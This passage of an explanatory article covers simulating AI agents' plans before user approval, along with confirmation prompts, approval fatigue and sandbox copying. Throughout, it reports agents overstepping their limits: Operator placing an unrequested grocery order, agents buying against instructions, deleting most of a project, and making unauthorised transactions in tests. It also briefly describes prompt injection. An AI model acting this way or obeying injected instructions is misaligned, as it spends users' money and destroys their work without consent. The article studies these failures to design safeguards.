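# Simulating an AI agent's plans so that users can approve them before they run

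## What simulating a plan before approval means

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to act on a user's behalf, for example by filling shopping baskets, sending messages or editing files. Simulating a plan before approval helps guard against mistakes the agent can make. The agent drafts several ways of doing a task, tries each one in an isolated copy of the real system or predicts its outcome, and shows the user a few of the results. Only the plan the user picks runs for real, and the user may pick none.

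An unapproved purchase of eggs illustrates the mistakes in question. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used its own web browser for errands such as ordering groceries. Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, asked it to find cheap eggs nearby. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*, which dates the incident to 7 February, Fowler had requested a price comparison, but Operator placed a delivery order for $31.43 without his consent. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) had stated that the agent should ask for approval before submitting an order. The company acknowledged the failure and committed to better safeguards.

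The same product could also behave as advertised. In AARP's *Are You Ready to Let an AI Agent Shop for You?*, a reporter gave Operator a grocery list. Operator noted that the ice cream was out of stock, asked about substituting another brand of plant-based hot dog, and stopped before paying. The rule held for this shopper but not for the other, and in both cases it depended on the model recognising when to ask.

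### The basic terms

A *side effect* is a change that an action makes outside the agent. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a dream trip to Disneyland. That one request results in a credit card charge, a changed account balance, an airline ticket, and a park ticket. Looking up the fares would have caused none of these.

An *irreversible action* has a side effect that nobody can undo, or that can be undone only with significant effort or expense. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, sort an agent's tools by their effects. Some only compute, some only read, some write changes that a later action can correct, and some, which the paper labels "destructive", make changes that nobody can undo. In the paper's simulated shop, adding an item to the cart is a correctable write and placing a paid order is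 destructive. The label depends on an action's consequences rather than its mechanism, so sending an email is destructive because the recipients have read it, even though it only adds a message to the mailbox. By this standard, Operator could have abandoned Fowler's errand without irreversible effects at any point before placing the order.

A *sandbox* is an isolated environment where actions run without touching the real system. *TClone* (2026), for instance, describes a research system that forks a live desktop into separate branches, rolls back the branches that fail and promotes selected results. The word is also commonly used for weaker isolation. In the code editor Visual Studio Code, sandboxing limits the files and network resources that a command can reach. But according to Visual Studio Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, turning it on does not block outbound network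 access by default, so a sandboxed command could still place a real order.

When no sandbox copy exists, a *world model* can predict what an action would lead to without running it. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) gives the classical form as ŝₜ₊₁ = WM(sₜ, aₜ), where the model takes the present state s and an action a and returns an estimate ŝ of the next state. A sandbox executes the action and shows what happened there, but a world model only estimates the result, so it can leave out a delivery fee that a real checkout page would have added.

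*Committing* a plan means letting its side effects happen in the real world. The term comes from databases, where a group of changes stays provisional until the system commits them together. *Cordon* (2026) applies this idea to agents by treating the whole task, including its pending effects, as one unit and putting a boundary before the irreversible commit.

### The loop in five steps

Take an invented order. A user wants a dozen eggs and a carton of milk in time for breakfast, for about $15.

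1. *Generate candidate plans.* A candidate plan is one sequence of actions that could do the task. The agent drafts four: express delivery tonight from the nearest shop, a supermarket's own delivery at seven tomorrow morning, pickup from that supermarket tonight, and the morning delivery again with a different brand of milk.
2. *Simulate them.* The agent runs each plan in a sandbox or puts it through a world model, as far as the completed order. The nearest shop charges $11 for the goods, then $6 for delivery and $7 for service and tip, so the express plan costs $24. Morning delivery comes to $13, or $13.20 with the other milk, and pickup to $9.
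3. *Pick a shortlist.* Express delivery goes because it is far over budget. The second brand of milk goes because a difference of 20 cents is not worth a decision. Two plans remain.
4. *Let the user choose or refuse.* The user sees a preview of each remaining plan: the items, the time, the full price. Taking neither is a valid answer.
5. *Commit the choice.* The user takes the pickup, and the agent places that order with the real supermarket. The other three plans never leave the simulation.

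He and Lim (2026), in *From Control to Foresight*, propose a very similar idea called "simulation-in-the-loop". He and Lim argue that agents already explore many possible paths internally while planning, but the user sees only the one the agent proposes. They suggest showing the user several simulated futures, each annotated with its risks and trade-offs, before anyone commits to a path. They distinguish this from ordinary planning, which looks for the best path, because the aim is to help the user understand the options and perhaps discover a constraint or preference that the original request left out.

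An agent can also use simulation to choose a plan without a person's approval. *DynaDrive-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that drive around a simulated city, includes a tool named SimAct, to which the agent submits up to four candidate plans. The simulator copies the current state of the city, fills the copy with only what the agent could know (typical traffic, service forecasts, incidents already seen) and runs each plan to the end of the day. It then recommends the cheapest plan that completes the day's tasks and reports each candidate's lateness, spending and energy margin. The agent must run the simulation at the start and again after any deviation, but it may override the recommendation.

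SimAct covers the first three steps and then lets the agent decide. That is reasonable in a benchmark, whose designers have defined a cost function. The breakfast order has no such function, so only the user can say whether staying home is worth $4.

### Three simpler safeguards

The most common alternative is a confirmation prompt, where the agent stops before its next risky action and asks whether to go ahead. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that the company ran the model without safeguards on 100 typical tasks and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse within minutes. The other five, including an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder set for the wrong date, were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe. OpenAI estimates that confirmations cut the risk from such mistakes by roughly 90%. Simulating four plans instead of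 asking one question needs to reduce the risk by more than that, or at least catch the mistakes that confirmations miss.

Across 607 test tasks, the model asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases that needed it, missing about one in twelve. Each prompt covers a single action and appears after the agent has already decided on the steps leading up to it. In He and Lim's example, an agent booking a flight proposes a cheap itinerary with a one-hour layover, and the user approves it, unaware of a 30% risk of delay. A simulation would have shown that option alongside a later flight that costs $50 more and carries no such risk. Frequent prompts also cause approval fatigue, where users who have seen many requests tend to approve them without reading.

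Approving a written plan lets the user review the whole task before the agent begins, but the plan lists intended steps and can omit their consequences. "Order eggs and milk from the nearest shop" sounds sensible, but it doesn't show the $13 in charges. Code edits can have more serious hidden effects. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) presents a benchmark of 640 code edits over 224 files. Edits that identified their target by line number silently corrupted 99.1% of the files when the files had since shifted by one line. A user who approves "replace line 40" can't foresee this from the plan, but running the edit on a copy would expose it.

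Undo, the last of the three, lets the agent act and repairs the damage afterwards. It suits changes to things the software controls. Visual Studio Code can restore a project's files to an earlier checkpoint, but according to its documentation, this does not reverse completed network requests, deployments or changes to external services. Payments are even harder to undo. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The retailer can show that the order came through the user's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. Each record may be accurate, but none ties the charge to the task the user set, so the user has to dispute the charge and can't simply undo it.

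*Cordon* describes a trade-off in when controls act. Early controls can block an effect before it does damage, while later ones can inspect more of what the agent did but may be unable to stop it. Simulation is meant to let users inspect the agent's actions that closely before any of them take effect. However, users are judging a copy or a prediction, and the real run may turn out differently.

### Why a sandbox cannot tell what the user wants

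A sandbox run can show what a plan would do, but not whether anyone wants it done. Operator's egg order would have passed any such test because nothing malfunctioned at the checkout. The problem was that the order didn't match Fowler's request. Other kinds of technical checks have the same limitation. Althoubi's verifier for shell commands (typed instructions to a computer's operating system) catches 95.8% of invalid commands before they run, but it wouldn't catch a valid command that deletes the wrong folder.

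The fourth step of the loop, specifically the option to refuse, would have saved Fowler the $31.43. Without a visible way to decline, accurate previews of three egg orders would still have steered someone who wanted a list of prices towards a purchase.

A plan can also stray from the user's wishes because of prompt injection. An attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The resulting plan may run without errors in a sandbox, so the defence at this stage depends on the preview showing the unwanted effect and the user noticing it.

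### Dry runs, the older relatives

Programmers have worked this way for decades. The build tool make, which dates from the 1970s, has an option that prints the commands it would run without running them. The file-copying program rsync has a "dry run" option that lists the files it would transfer or delete. Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud servers, comes closest to the loop. Its plan command prints what it would create, change and destroy, and an administrator can save that plan and later apply exactly those changes.

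These tools have two advantages that an agent usually lacks. First, their developers know what each command changes, so they can build a dry run into the program itself, whereas a supermarket's website has no dry-run option for an agent to use. Second, the administrator has normally written the configuration that Terraform is about to apply, and so already knows what the plan is for, while an agent's user may be looking at a plan that nobody has seen before.

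### What products do now

Most agent products in late 2026 ask for confirmation but do not simulate alternatives. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists purchases, emails and deletions among the actions that may need extra review. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes a "watch mode" in the successor to Operator that requires the user to supervise the agent on certain sites, though OpenAI cautions that its safeguards do not eliminate all risks. Mistral's agent stops before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an external system, according to the company's *Safety and approvals*. Grok Bot users can write their own rules, and xAI's *Use Grok Bot* suggests "Ask first before sending any external email." These prompts matter more now that OpenAI's agents can complete purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, which launched in November 2026, as Slashdot's *ChatGPT's New Wallet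 Lets AI Agents Shop For You* (2026) reported.

Much of the evidence about simulating plans before approval covers only parts of the process. OpenAI's figures are for confirmation prompts without simulation. SimAct simulates and ranks plans but does not include user approval, and TClone provides branching copies on which a simulation could run. He and Lim describe nearly the whole process, but their perspective paper argues from scenarios and reports no experiment.

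## Deciding which actions to simulate and ask about

An agent that sent every action through the five-step loop would take longer than the user doing the errand by hand. Looking up the price of eggs needs no approval, and buying a $400 plane ticket probably does. A builder needs a rule for the cases in between, and a good starting point is a 1999 account by Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft.

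Horvitz wrote about programs that offer help unprompted, such as one that reads a user's email and proposes calendar entries for the meetings it finds. Because the user's wishes are uncertain, he proposed that the program compare the *expected utilities* of acting, asking and doing nothing, and choose the option with the highest. An option's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. The program should act if it is very likely to be right about what the user wants, do nothing if it is very likely to be wrong, and ask if the probability is in between. The same calculation works for an agent that already has a plan, except that the main uncertainty is whether the plan does what the user requested.

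### A rule for asking

The calculation needs six quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the plan is wrong
- *L*, the loss if a wrong plan runs
- *q*, the chance that the user catches a wrong plan when asked
- *c*, the cost of simulating the plan and asking, including the user's time
- *r*, the chance that the user refuses a good plan
- *G*, the cost of that refusal, such as a missed sale

If the agent goes ahead without asking, the expected loss is pL. If it asks, the user pays c every time. A wrong plan then does damage only when the user misses it, which adds p(1 − q)L. A good plan may meet a mistaken refusal, which adds (1 − p)rG. Asking is therefore better when

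pL > c + p(1 − q)L + (1 − p)rG

and subtracting p(1 − q)L from both sides leaves

**pqL > c + (1 − p)rG**

The left side is the damage that asking prevents on average, and the right side is what asking costs.

In this example, p = 0.05, q = 0.6, c = $0.50, r = 0.1 and G = $5. For a non-refundable $400 flight that might be on the wrong date, asking prevents 0.05 × 0.6 × $400 = $12 of damage and costs $0.50 + 0.95 × 0.1 × $5, or about $0.98, so the agent should ask. For a $10 purchase, asking prevents only $0.30 of damage at the same cost, so the agent should go ahead. The damage prevented equals the cost of asking when the potential loss is $32.50.

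Three of these values have some basis in experiments. The five more serious mistakes in OpenAI's 100 Operator tasks give p = 0.05. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people approved or denied every action of a simulated agent. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task and allowed 94.1% of those the task required, so q was about 0.6 and r about 0.06. However, seven of the 18 actions in that test went beyond the task, and people may not look as closely when only one plan in twenty is bad.

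The break-even loss moves a great deal with p and q. With the other values unchanged:

| Chance the plan is wrong (p) | Chance the user catches it (q) | Ask when the loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.6 | $7.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.6 | $32.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.3 | $65 |
| 0.01 | 0.6 | $166 |

Fowler's $31.43 egg order is just below the break-even loss at p = 0.05, so an agent applying the rule would have bought the eggs without asking. But that value of p is an average over many tasks. An agent about to place an order for someone who wanted a list of prices is much more likely to be wrong, and at p = 0.5 the break-even loss drops to $2.50. An agent that has misread the request will probably misjudge p as well, so it is safer to estimate p from records of how often each type of action goes wrong than from the agent's own confidence.

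If the user can undo an action, L is only the effort of undoing it, such as the few seconds it takes to remove a wrong item from a shopping cart. L is an average, so it has to include rare disasters. If a clean-up command usually causes at most five minutes of repairs but wipes out $20,000 worth of work one time in a hundred, its L is more than $200. Some losses, such as an embarrassing email to a professor, have no obvious price. For these, the builder can ask whether the user would pay $32.50 to avoid the loss.

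So far, c has covered both simulating and asking, but an agent can also ask without simulating. If a preview raises the user's chance of catching a wrong plan from q₁ to q₂, and doesn't change how often they mistakenly refuse a good one, the simulation is worth up to p(q₂ − q₁)L. An improvement from 0.6 to 0.8 would justify spending up to $4 to simulate the $400 flight, but only up to 40 cents for a $40 purchase. The size of the improvement depends on what the preview contains. An agent can also simulate without asking. If a trial run exposes a broken command, the agent can drop the plan itself, which lowers p without taking any of the user's time.

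### Placing checks in a long task

Horvitz's calculation handles one decision, but agents' tasks can run to dozens of steps, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to such sequences. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks, including booking a trip and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. Most of the time the participants checked only at the end, and seven of the eight disliked this.

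The participants mostly dealt with errors in the same way, which the researchers call the confirmation-diagnosis-correction-redo pattern. The user checks whether the result is right. If it isn't, the user goes through the history from the beginning to find the first wrong step, tells the agent how to correct it, and waits while the agent redoes everything from that step onwards.

Each part of the pattern takes time, so Zhou and colleagues looked for the placement of checks that minimises the total. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time to finish the task is

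T(i, j) = confirm + P(no error) × V(j) + Σₘ P(first error at m) × [(m − i) × diagnose + correct + (j − m + 1) × redo + V(m − 1)]

The sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j. V(k) is the expected time still needed once the user has verified step k, assuming the best placement of later checks. If the agent gets each step right with probability s, then P(no error) is s to the power j − i, and P(first error at m) is the chance of m − i − 1 correct steps followed by a wrong one. This version assumes every step has the same accuracy and timings, but the paper's formula lets them vary. An algorithm starts from the last step, where there is always a check, and works backwards to find the best next check from each point.

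The shopping task in their experiment shows the trade-off. It had eight 20-second steps, and the agent got each step right 87.5% of the time, so it got all eight right in 34% of cases. With a single check at the end, the agent has to redo an average of 3.4 steps after its first error, which takes 68 seconds. Adding a check after step four reduces that to 2.2 steps, or 44 seconds. The extra check is worthwhile if it takes the user less than 24 seconds, even before counting the easier diagnosis. If the agent got 99% of steps right, the same check would save only three seconds.

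Zhou and colleagues then tested their schedule on 48 people, who supervised simulated agents in shopping, image editing and the cooking game Overcooked. Each person did every kind of task both with checks along the way and with a single check at the end. Checks along the way reduced the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.54%), and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them. Each check also took 38% less time, because users had only the latest steps to consider.

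Intermediate checks reduced the time taken by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and by about 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it went wrong late. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, but with an agent that usually succeeds, most of the extra checks would find nothing.

The error rates come from older models; the researchers cite GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 as current. They set their agents' accuracy at 87.5% to 93% per step, based on their own trial runs, and noted that this was in line with success rates of around 30% on multi-step benchmarks. A builder should measure the accuracy of the agent in use and recompute the schedule, which will probably call for fewer checks.

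Long tasks remain risky for newer agents, though. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of "dots", always-on agents that take on one task after another. What a dot was allowed to do often changed between tasks, sometimes without the user telling it. When OpenAI raised the number of tasks between the first and the last from five to ten, the share of runs with a scope violation rose from 8.6% to 19.7%. None of the violations was severe. In a typical one, the dot carried information from one task into an unrelated one.

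The formula counts only time and assumes that the agent can redo any step, which isn't true of a payment to the wrong company. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future work explore mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. A builder can apply the asking rule to each irreversible action and use the schedule for the steps in between. Simulation makes this easier because the agent can redo even the payment while the whole task is running in a sandbox, so the irreversible actions can wait for one decision at the end.

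### Approval fatigue

The asking rule treats q as fixed, which assumes the user reads the fiftieth prompt as carefully as the first. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, found many cases where this assumption fails. They collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of AI coding agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, and the rest describe demonstrated attacks or weaknesses.

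User review played a part in 105 of the reports. In 80, users had automatically approved the agent's actions, for example by turning on "YOLO mode", a setting that stops all prompts. Zhong and colleagues explain that users accept this risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, some of which also involved automatic approval, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For instance, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

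In 40% of the cases where the researchers could tell whether recovery was possible, nobody could fully recover what was lost. One user of the code editor Cursor turned off its delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

These reports cannot show how often approval fails in general, because people post about disasters but hardly anyone files a report when a prompt prevents one. They do show that needless prompts can lead a user to turn on automatic approval to avoid questions about trivial edits, which also sets q to zero for important deletions.

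An unnecessary question therefore does more harm than taking up the user's time. Suppose ten trivial prompts reduce the user's chance of catching a mistake in the $400 flight from 0.6 to 0.4. The expected damage rises by 0.05 × 0.2 × $400 = $4, or 40 cents per prompt. Added to the 50 cents already counted in c, that nearly doubles the cost of each prompt. The size of that drop is invented, but a builder can look for the real one by checking whether users approve faster and catch fewer planted mistakes as a session goes on.

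A system can prompt users less often by combining prompts. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS, which holds an agent's file changes in a separate layer until the user reviews them all together. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it (99%) and interrupted the user less. In 11 other tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the remaining three, the changes stayed in the separate layer, where the user could still reject them. Holding changes back does not protect secrets such as passwords, which an agent learns as soon as it reads them, so YoloFS still asks before an agent opens sensitive files.

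### Rules that users write in advance

A user could also settle some decisions once, before the agent starts. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions involving email, an airport trip and the paperwork afterwards. The tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

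Yan compared three designs. In the first, 34 participants decided on every action. In the second, a model allowed eight actions and left the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, for each of 44 participants to decide. In the third, 35 participants set rules beforehand by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

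| Design | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|
| User decides every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model decides when to ask | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| User writes rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The people who wrote rules had the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than those who decided every action. They also blocked less than the group with the model, but that difference was not reliable once Yan corrected for several comparisons. Including the time spent writing rules, they did not reliably spend less time than those who decided every action.

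Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so most rules left the decision for later. Under the "ask" rules, participants saw prompts for 199 cases of overreach and approved 133 (67%). People who decided every action approved only 40% of the same kinds of request. Part of this gap may be due to selection, because anyone who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts about it, which left the more permissive people to answer. But the result is evidence against the claim that cutting the number of prompts will by itself make users more careful.

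Asking at the right moment doesn't always prevent overreach. In the group with the model, the model flagged every case, but participants approved 46% of them anyway. Selective asking still protected users nearly as well as asking about everything, with eight fewer prompts. That makes it the most promising of the three designs, although the model was tested on only one scripted day.

"Never" rules worked when people chose them, blocking 31 cases of overreach without anyone having to read a prompt. They suit actions that a user can rule out without knowing the details, such as spending above a set limit.

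*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, July 2026) studied when people want an agent to ask before acting. Twenty computer science students used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, for five everyday tasks. After each task, they rated how much they wanted the agent to ask first, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.65 for emailing a professor and 2.85 for finding a payment deadline in a folder of documents. The agent had sent the email without showing it to them. All 20 students objected, and 18 said they had wanted a preview, even though most considered the email adequate. One had explicitly told the agent to send the message and still thought it should have paused.

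High stakes alone did not produce this reaction. The students also had the agent identify the correct final version of a graded assignment, and an error could have meant submitting the wrong file. They rated the need for approval at only 2.40, probably because the agent just gave them an answer they could check. The email differed in several ways: nobody could take it back, another person would read it, and that person was a professor. The study cannot show which of these differences mattered. The asking rule would treat the two tasks differently because identifying a file has no side effect.

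From these results, Pochampally and colleagues propose permissions by type of action: always ask before sending email, never ask before searching files, and ask once about writing files and remember the answer. They warn that if the settings become too detailed, users may just pick ones that are too permissive or too restrictive. A builder could reduce that risk with defaults. By default, ordinary searches would run without asking, changes to files would wait for a single review, each outgoing message would be previewed, and purchases would follow the asking rule. Reading bank records or private messages needs stricter limits than other searches. Several students were uneasy that the agent had read financial documents unrelated to their question.

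Yan's participants also wanted to be asked, as their rules show, and then approved most of what the agent asked about. A preference for being asked is a good reason to offer a prompt, but it is weak evidence about q, which only a test with deliberately wrong plans can measure.

### How reliably agents ask

All of this assumes that the agent asks when it should. In OpenAI's tests, the first version of Operator asked in 92% of the cases that called for it. OpenAI (2025) reported 94% for an updated version in May, with no misses among the financial transactions in the test. In July, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reported 91.0% for Operator's successor, which OpenAI said was an underestimate because of flaws in the test. The successor did better on critical actions, scoring 100% for financial transactions and for changes to who can access a document, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages.

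The newer figures are about the same. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model that July, scored 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes messages and 0.93 for confirmations in general. In the same comparison, the older GPT-5.2 scored 1.00, 1.00 and 0.94. Agents became far more capable over this period, but the overall rate at which they asked for confirmation stayed between 91% and 94%.

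In September 2026, OpenAI published a different measurement for GPT-6 Astra, the rate at which the agent caused unwanted outcomes in realistic workplace software. The tests were adversarial, with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files, so the rates do not apply to ordinary use. OpenAI ran each model with and without a written policy on when to get the user's approval.

| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, without policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
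|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy prevented four-fifths of Sol's unauthorised transactions but only about a third of Astra's. Astra made fewer mistakes to begin with, and the ones it did make were harder to prevent by telling it to ask. A better model lowers p, so the potential loss must be larger before asking is worthwhile. But one unauthorised transaction in 23 difficult cases is still too many to let purchases through unchecked.

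These scores mostly measure how often an agent fails to ask when it should, not how often it asks needlessly. An agent that asked before every click would never miss a required confirmation, but its users would soon turn the prompts off. OpenAI tells developers that GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask when an answer could materially change the result, so it may stop when the user expects it to continue. A full test would measure both missed and needless questions.

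Even if an agent always asks for confirmation, the user still has to catch its mistakes. If the agent asks 93% of the time and the user catches 60% of the mistakes it asks about, together they stop 56%. Having the agent ask every time would add only four percentage points, while raising the user's catch rate to 70% would add nine. By this measure, OpenAI's estimate that confirmations cut Operator's risk by roughly 90% looks optimistic, because users would have had to catch nine mistakes in ten even if the agent had always asked. An email to the wrong recipient may be easier to spot than the tempting extras in Yan's test, but that may not explain the whole gap between 60% and 90%.

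A builder can put the check in the software that passes the agent's requests to its tools, so that a payment cannot go through without approval, whatever the model decides. This requires identifying which tools make payments. Yan built a version in which a language model sorted tools by their descriptions, and simulated "never" rules on 120 tools, many of them ambiguous. The rules missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11%. GPT-5.6 Sol's miss rate for confirmations in general was lower, at 7%, but the two tests are very different. For an agent with a few dozen known tools, labelling each one by hand is a better option.

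## Running a plan on a copy of the real system

The most direct way to find out what a plan does is to run it on a copy of the machine the agent uses. This works well for files and programs on the machine, but less well for whatever the machine connects to, because copying a browser does not copy the websites it opens.

### How to copy a machine

Copies start from a snapshot, which is a saved state of a machine or program. The snapshot needs to include memory as well as files, because an agent halfway through a form has open windows and typed text that are not on the disk yet. The memory and files also have to match. Dong, Du and colleagues explain in *DeltaBox* (2026) that if only the files go back to an earlier state, a running program may still have file contents in memory that no longer exist on the disk.

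Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, built a copying system for agents that operate a desktop by mouse and keyboard. The desktop runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one. At each step of a task, the process is as follows:

1. *Save.* The agent proposes three possible next actions. Meanwhile, the system takes a snapshot of the virtual machine's processor state, memory and disk.
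2. *Copy.* Three more virtual machines each receive a private copy of that memory and disk, so nothing that happens in one can affect another.
3. *Check the start.* The system waits for the screens to settle, compares them and records any differences.
4. *Run.* Each copy carries out one of the three actions. It can then continue for a few more steps, with the agent choosing each one from what that copy's screen shows.
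5. *Compare.* The same AI model, now acting as a judge, looks at the screenshots from all three copies and picks a winner.
6. *Discard.* The system carries out the winner's first action on the original machine and drops everything else the copies did.

The number of copies, usually written K, can be larger than three. To preview whole plans, a builder would run each plan to the end in its own copy, then show the results to the user instead of to a judge.

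### Copying time and copy-on-write

Giving every candidate a full copy takes time and memory. *Copy-on-write* storage avoids much of this copying. A new copy at first shares all its data with the original, and when either one changes a block, the system copies only that block. This suits agents because they change little at a time. In the coding tasks that Dong and colleagues measured, an average step changed 12.2% of the agent's memory and about 0.005% of its files.

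DeltaBox, a system first published in May 2026, keeps files in a stack of layers. To save a state, it freezes the top layer and adds an empty one above it to record all later changes. To go back, it switches to an earlier stack. It also keeps a frozen duplicate of the running program, including its memory, and starts new copies from that duplicate.

Dong and colleagues compared DeltaBox with E2B and CubeSandbox, two sandbox systems that save whole virtual machines, and with the simple method of copying the files and repeating everything the agent had done. The table gives average times in milliseconds.

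| System | Save a state | Return to a state |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.83 | 1.86 |
| CubeSandbox | 839.8 | 643.9 |
| E2B | 1,072 | 424.7 |
| Copy files and repeat actions | 313.2 | 14,221 |

In these tests, an average search for a bug fix involved saving the state 26 times and restoring it 28 times. This adds about 40 seconds at E2B's speeds and about a third of a second at DeltaBox's. Most of DeltaBox's delay overlaps with the time the agent spends waiting for its model to reply.

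DeltaBox separates its branches less completely than systems that give each branch its own virtual machine. All branches run in one virtual machine, and DeltaBox saves only the files in the task's project folder. If a plan deleted a file outside that folder, it would disappear for every branch, and rolling back would not restore it. To catch such deletions, a builder needs a copy of the whole disk.

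*TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) applies copy-on-write to much larger programs. It copies a running *container*, an isolated group of programs that behaves like a machine of its own. In tests on Innovus, a chip-design program, it duplicated a session in 1.03 seconds for one chip and 3.01 seconds for a larger one. The usual method, saving the session to disk and loading it into a new process, took 86.5 and 185.7 seconds. TimeTravelContainer needs no administrator rights and runs on Linux, macOS and Windows, so an agent could use it on the user's own computer.

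These times determine how many plans an agent can try. Suppose a user will wait three minutes for a set of options, and the agent makes its copies one after another. If each copy takes 86.5 seconds, making two takes nearly the full three minutes, before any plan has run. At 1.03 seconds each, the agent can make six copies in about six seconds.

Memory is a second limit. With the smaller chip, six independent sessions used 27.9 GB after some editing, while six copy-on-write sessions used 12.2 GB. Going by the figures for two and six copies, each extra independent session adds about 4.5 GB and each extra copy-on-write session about 1.4 GB, so 32 GB would hold six independent sessions or about 20 copy-on-write ones. Copy-on-write saves less memory as the plans diverge. For six copies of the larger chip, the saving fell from 72% just after copying to 34% once each copy had been edited separately.

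Whole desktops fall between these cases. *TClone* copies a desktop's windows and clipboard along with its programs and files. It started 16 copies on an ordinary desktop PC in about 10 seconds, while a standard Linux tool for saving and restoring programs took more than 50 seconds.

Faster copying makes little difference for a short task. Zhou and colleagues' eight-step shopping task takes 160 seconds, so making a copy in one second adds less than 1% to the time. Fast copying is more useful when the programs are large or when the agent tries alternatives at many points within a plan. Copies may have to wait while the user decides. TimeTravelContainer can pause a copy, which frees the processor, or move its private data to disk, which frees memory as well.

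### What agents gained from real outcomes

Nguyen and colleagues used their parallel virtual machines to test whether agents choose better when they can see what each action would really do. The agents attempted 360 everyday desktop tasks, with a limit of 15 or 50 steps. Depending on the run, the judge saw real screenshots from the copies, a model's written prediction of the next screens, or only the proposed actions. The researchers also varied whether the agent had a tutorial for the task.

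The table gives the percentage of tasks completed by Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model, when the judge could look two steps ahead.

| What the judge saw | No tutorial, 15 steps | No tutorial, 50 steps | Tutorial, 15 steps | Tutorial, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed actions only | 43.8 | 47.4 | 51.7 | 57.4 |
| Predicted outcomes | 44.9 | 49.4 | 50.1 | 51.5 |
| Real outcomes | 48.0 | 50.6 | 51.6 | 57.7 |

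Without a tutorial, real outcomes raised the success rate by 4.2 and 3.2 percentage points, and predicted outcomes raised it by 1.1 and 2.0. With only one step of lookahead, even real outcomes changed it by less than a point. With a tutorial, neither real nor predicted outcomes helped reliably, but the tutorial itself raised the success rate of an agent with a judge by 8 to 10 points.

Real outcomes helped most when the instructions were incomplete. One task was to travel to Neptune in Celestia, a program that shows the night sky. The tutorial said to press a key, double-click or right-click. Only the right-click worked, because the tutorial had left out a step that the other two needed. An agent without copies of the system pressed the key and ran out of its five steps. An agent with copies tried all three on them, saw which one worked and finished in four steps. Across 33 Celestia tasks,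 showing another Qwen model the real outcomes of two steps raised its success rate from 41.4% to 54.5%.

More often, the judge had the right information and misread it. Nguyen and colleagues had a model classify 2,116 failed runs in which the judge had seen real outcomes. The most common problem was that the agent could not tell whether the task was complete. In one run, the user wanted to reopen the last closed browser tab. The tab had already reopened, but the judge chose to press the shortcut again.

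A person might have noticed the tab. The study had no human judges, so it doesn't show how much the same screenshots would help a user, and it measured completed tasks rather than prevented mistakes. Its models were fairly small and had not been trained to judge outcomes. Still, when an agent runs ten plans and shows the user two, a model has probably chosen those two, and it may choose badly even if the copy is accurate.

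### Which actions an agent can rehearse

An agent should rehearse an action only if the result can be thrown away. Fareed (2026), in *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows*, sets out conditions for this while addressing a different problem. To save time, a system starts a step before the previous one has finished, using a guess at its input. If the guess is wrong, the system discards the work and runs the step again. Fareed allows this only if the step meets at least one of three conditions:

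1. It has no side effects, like looking something up.
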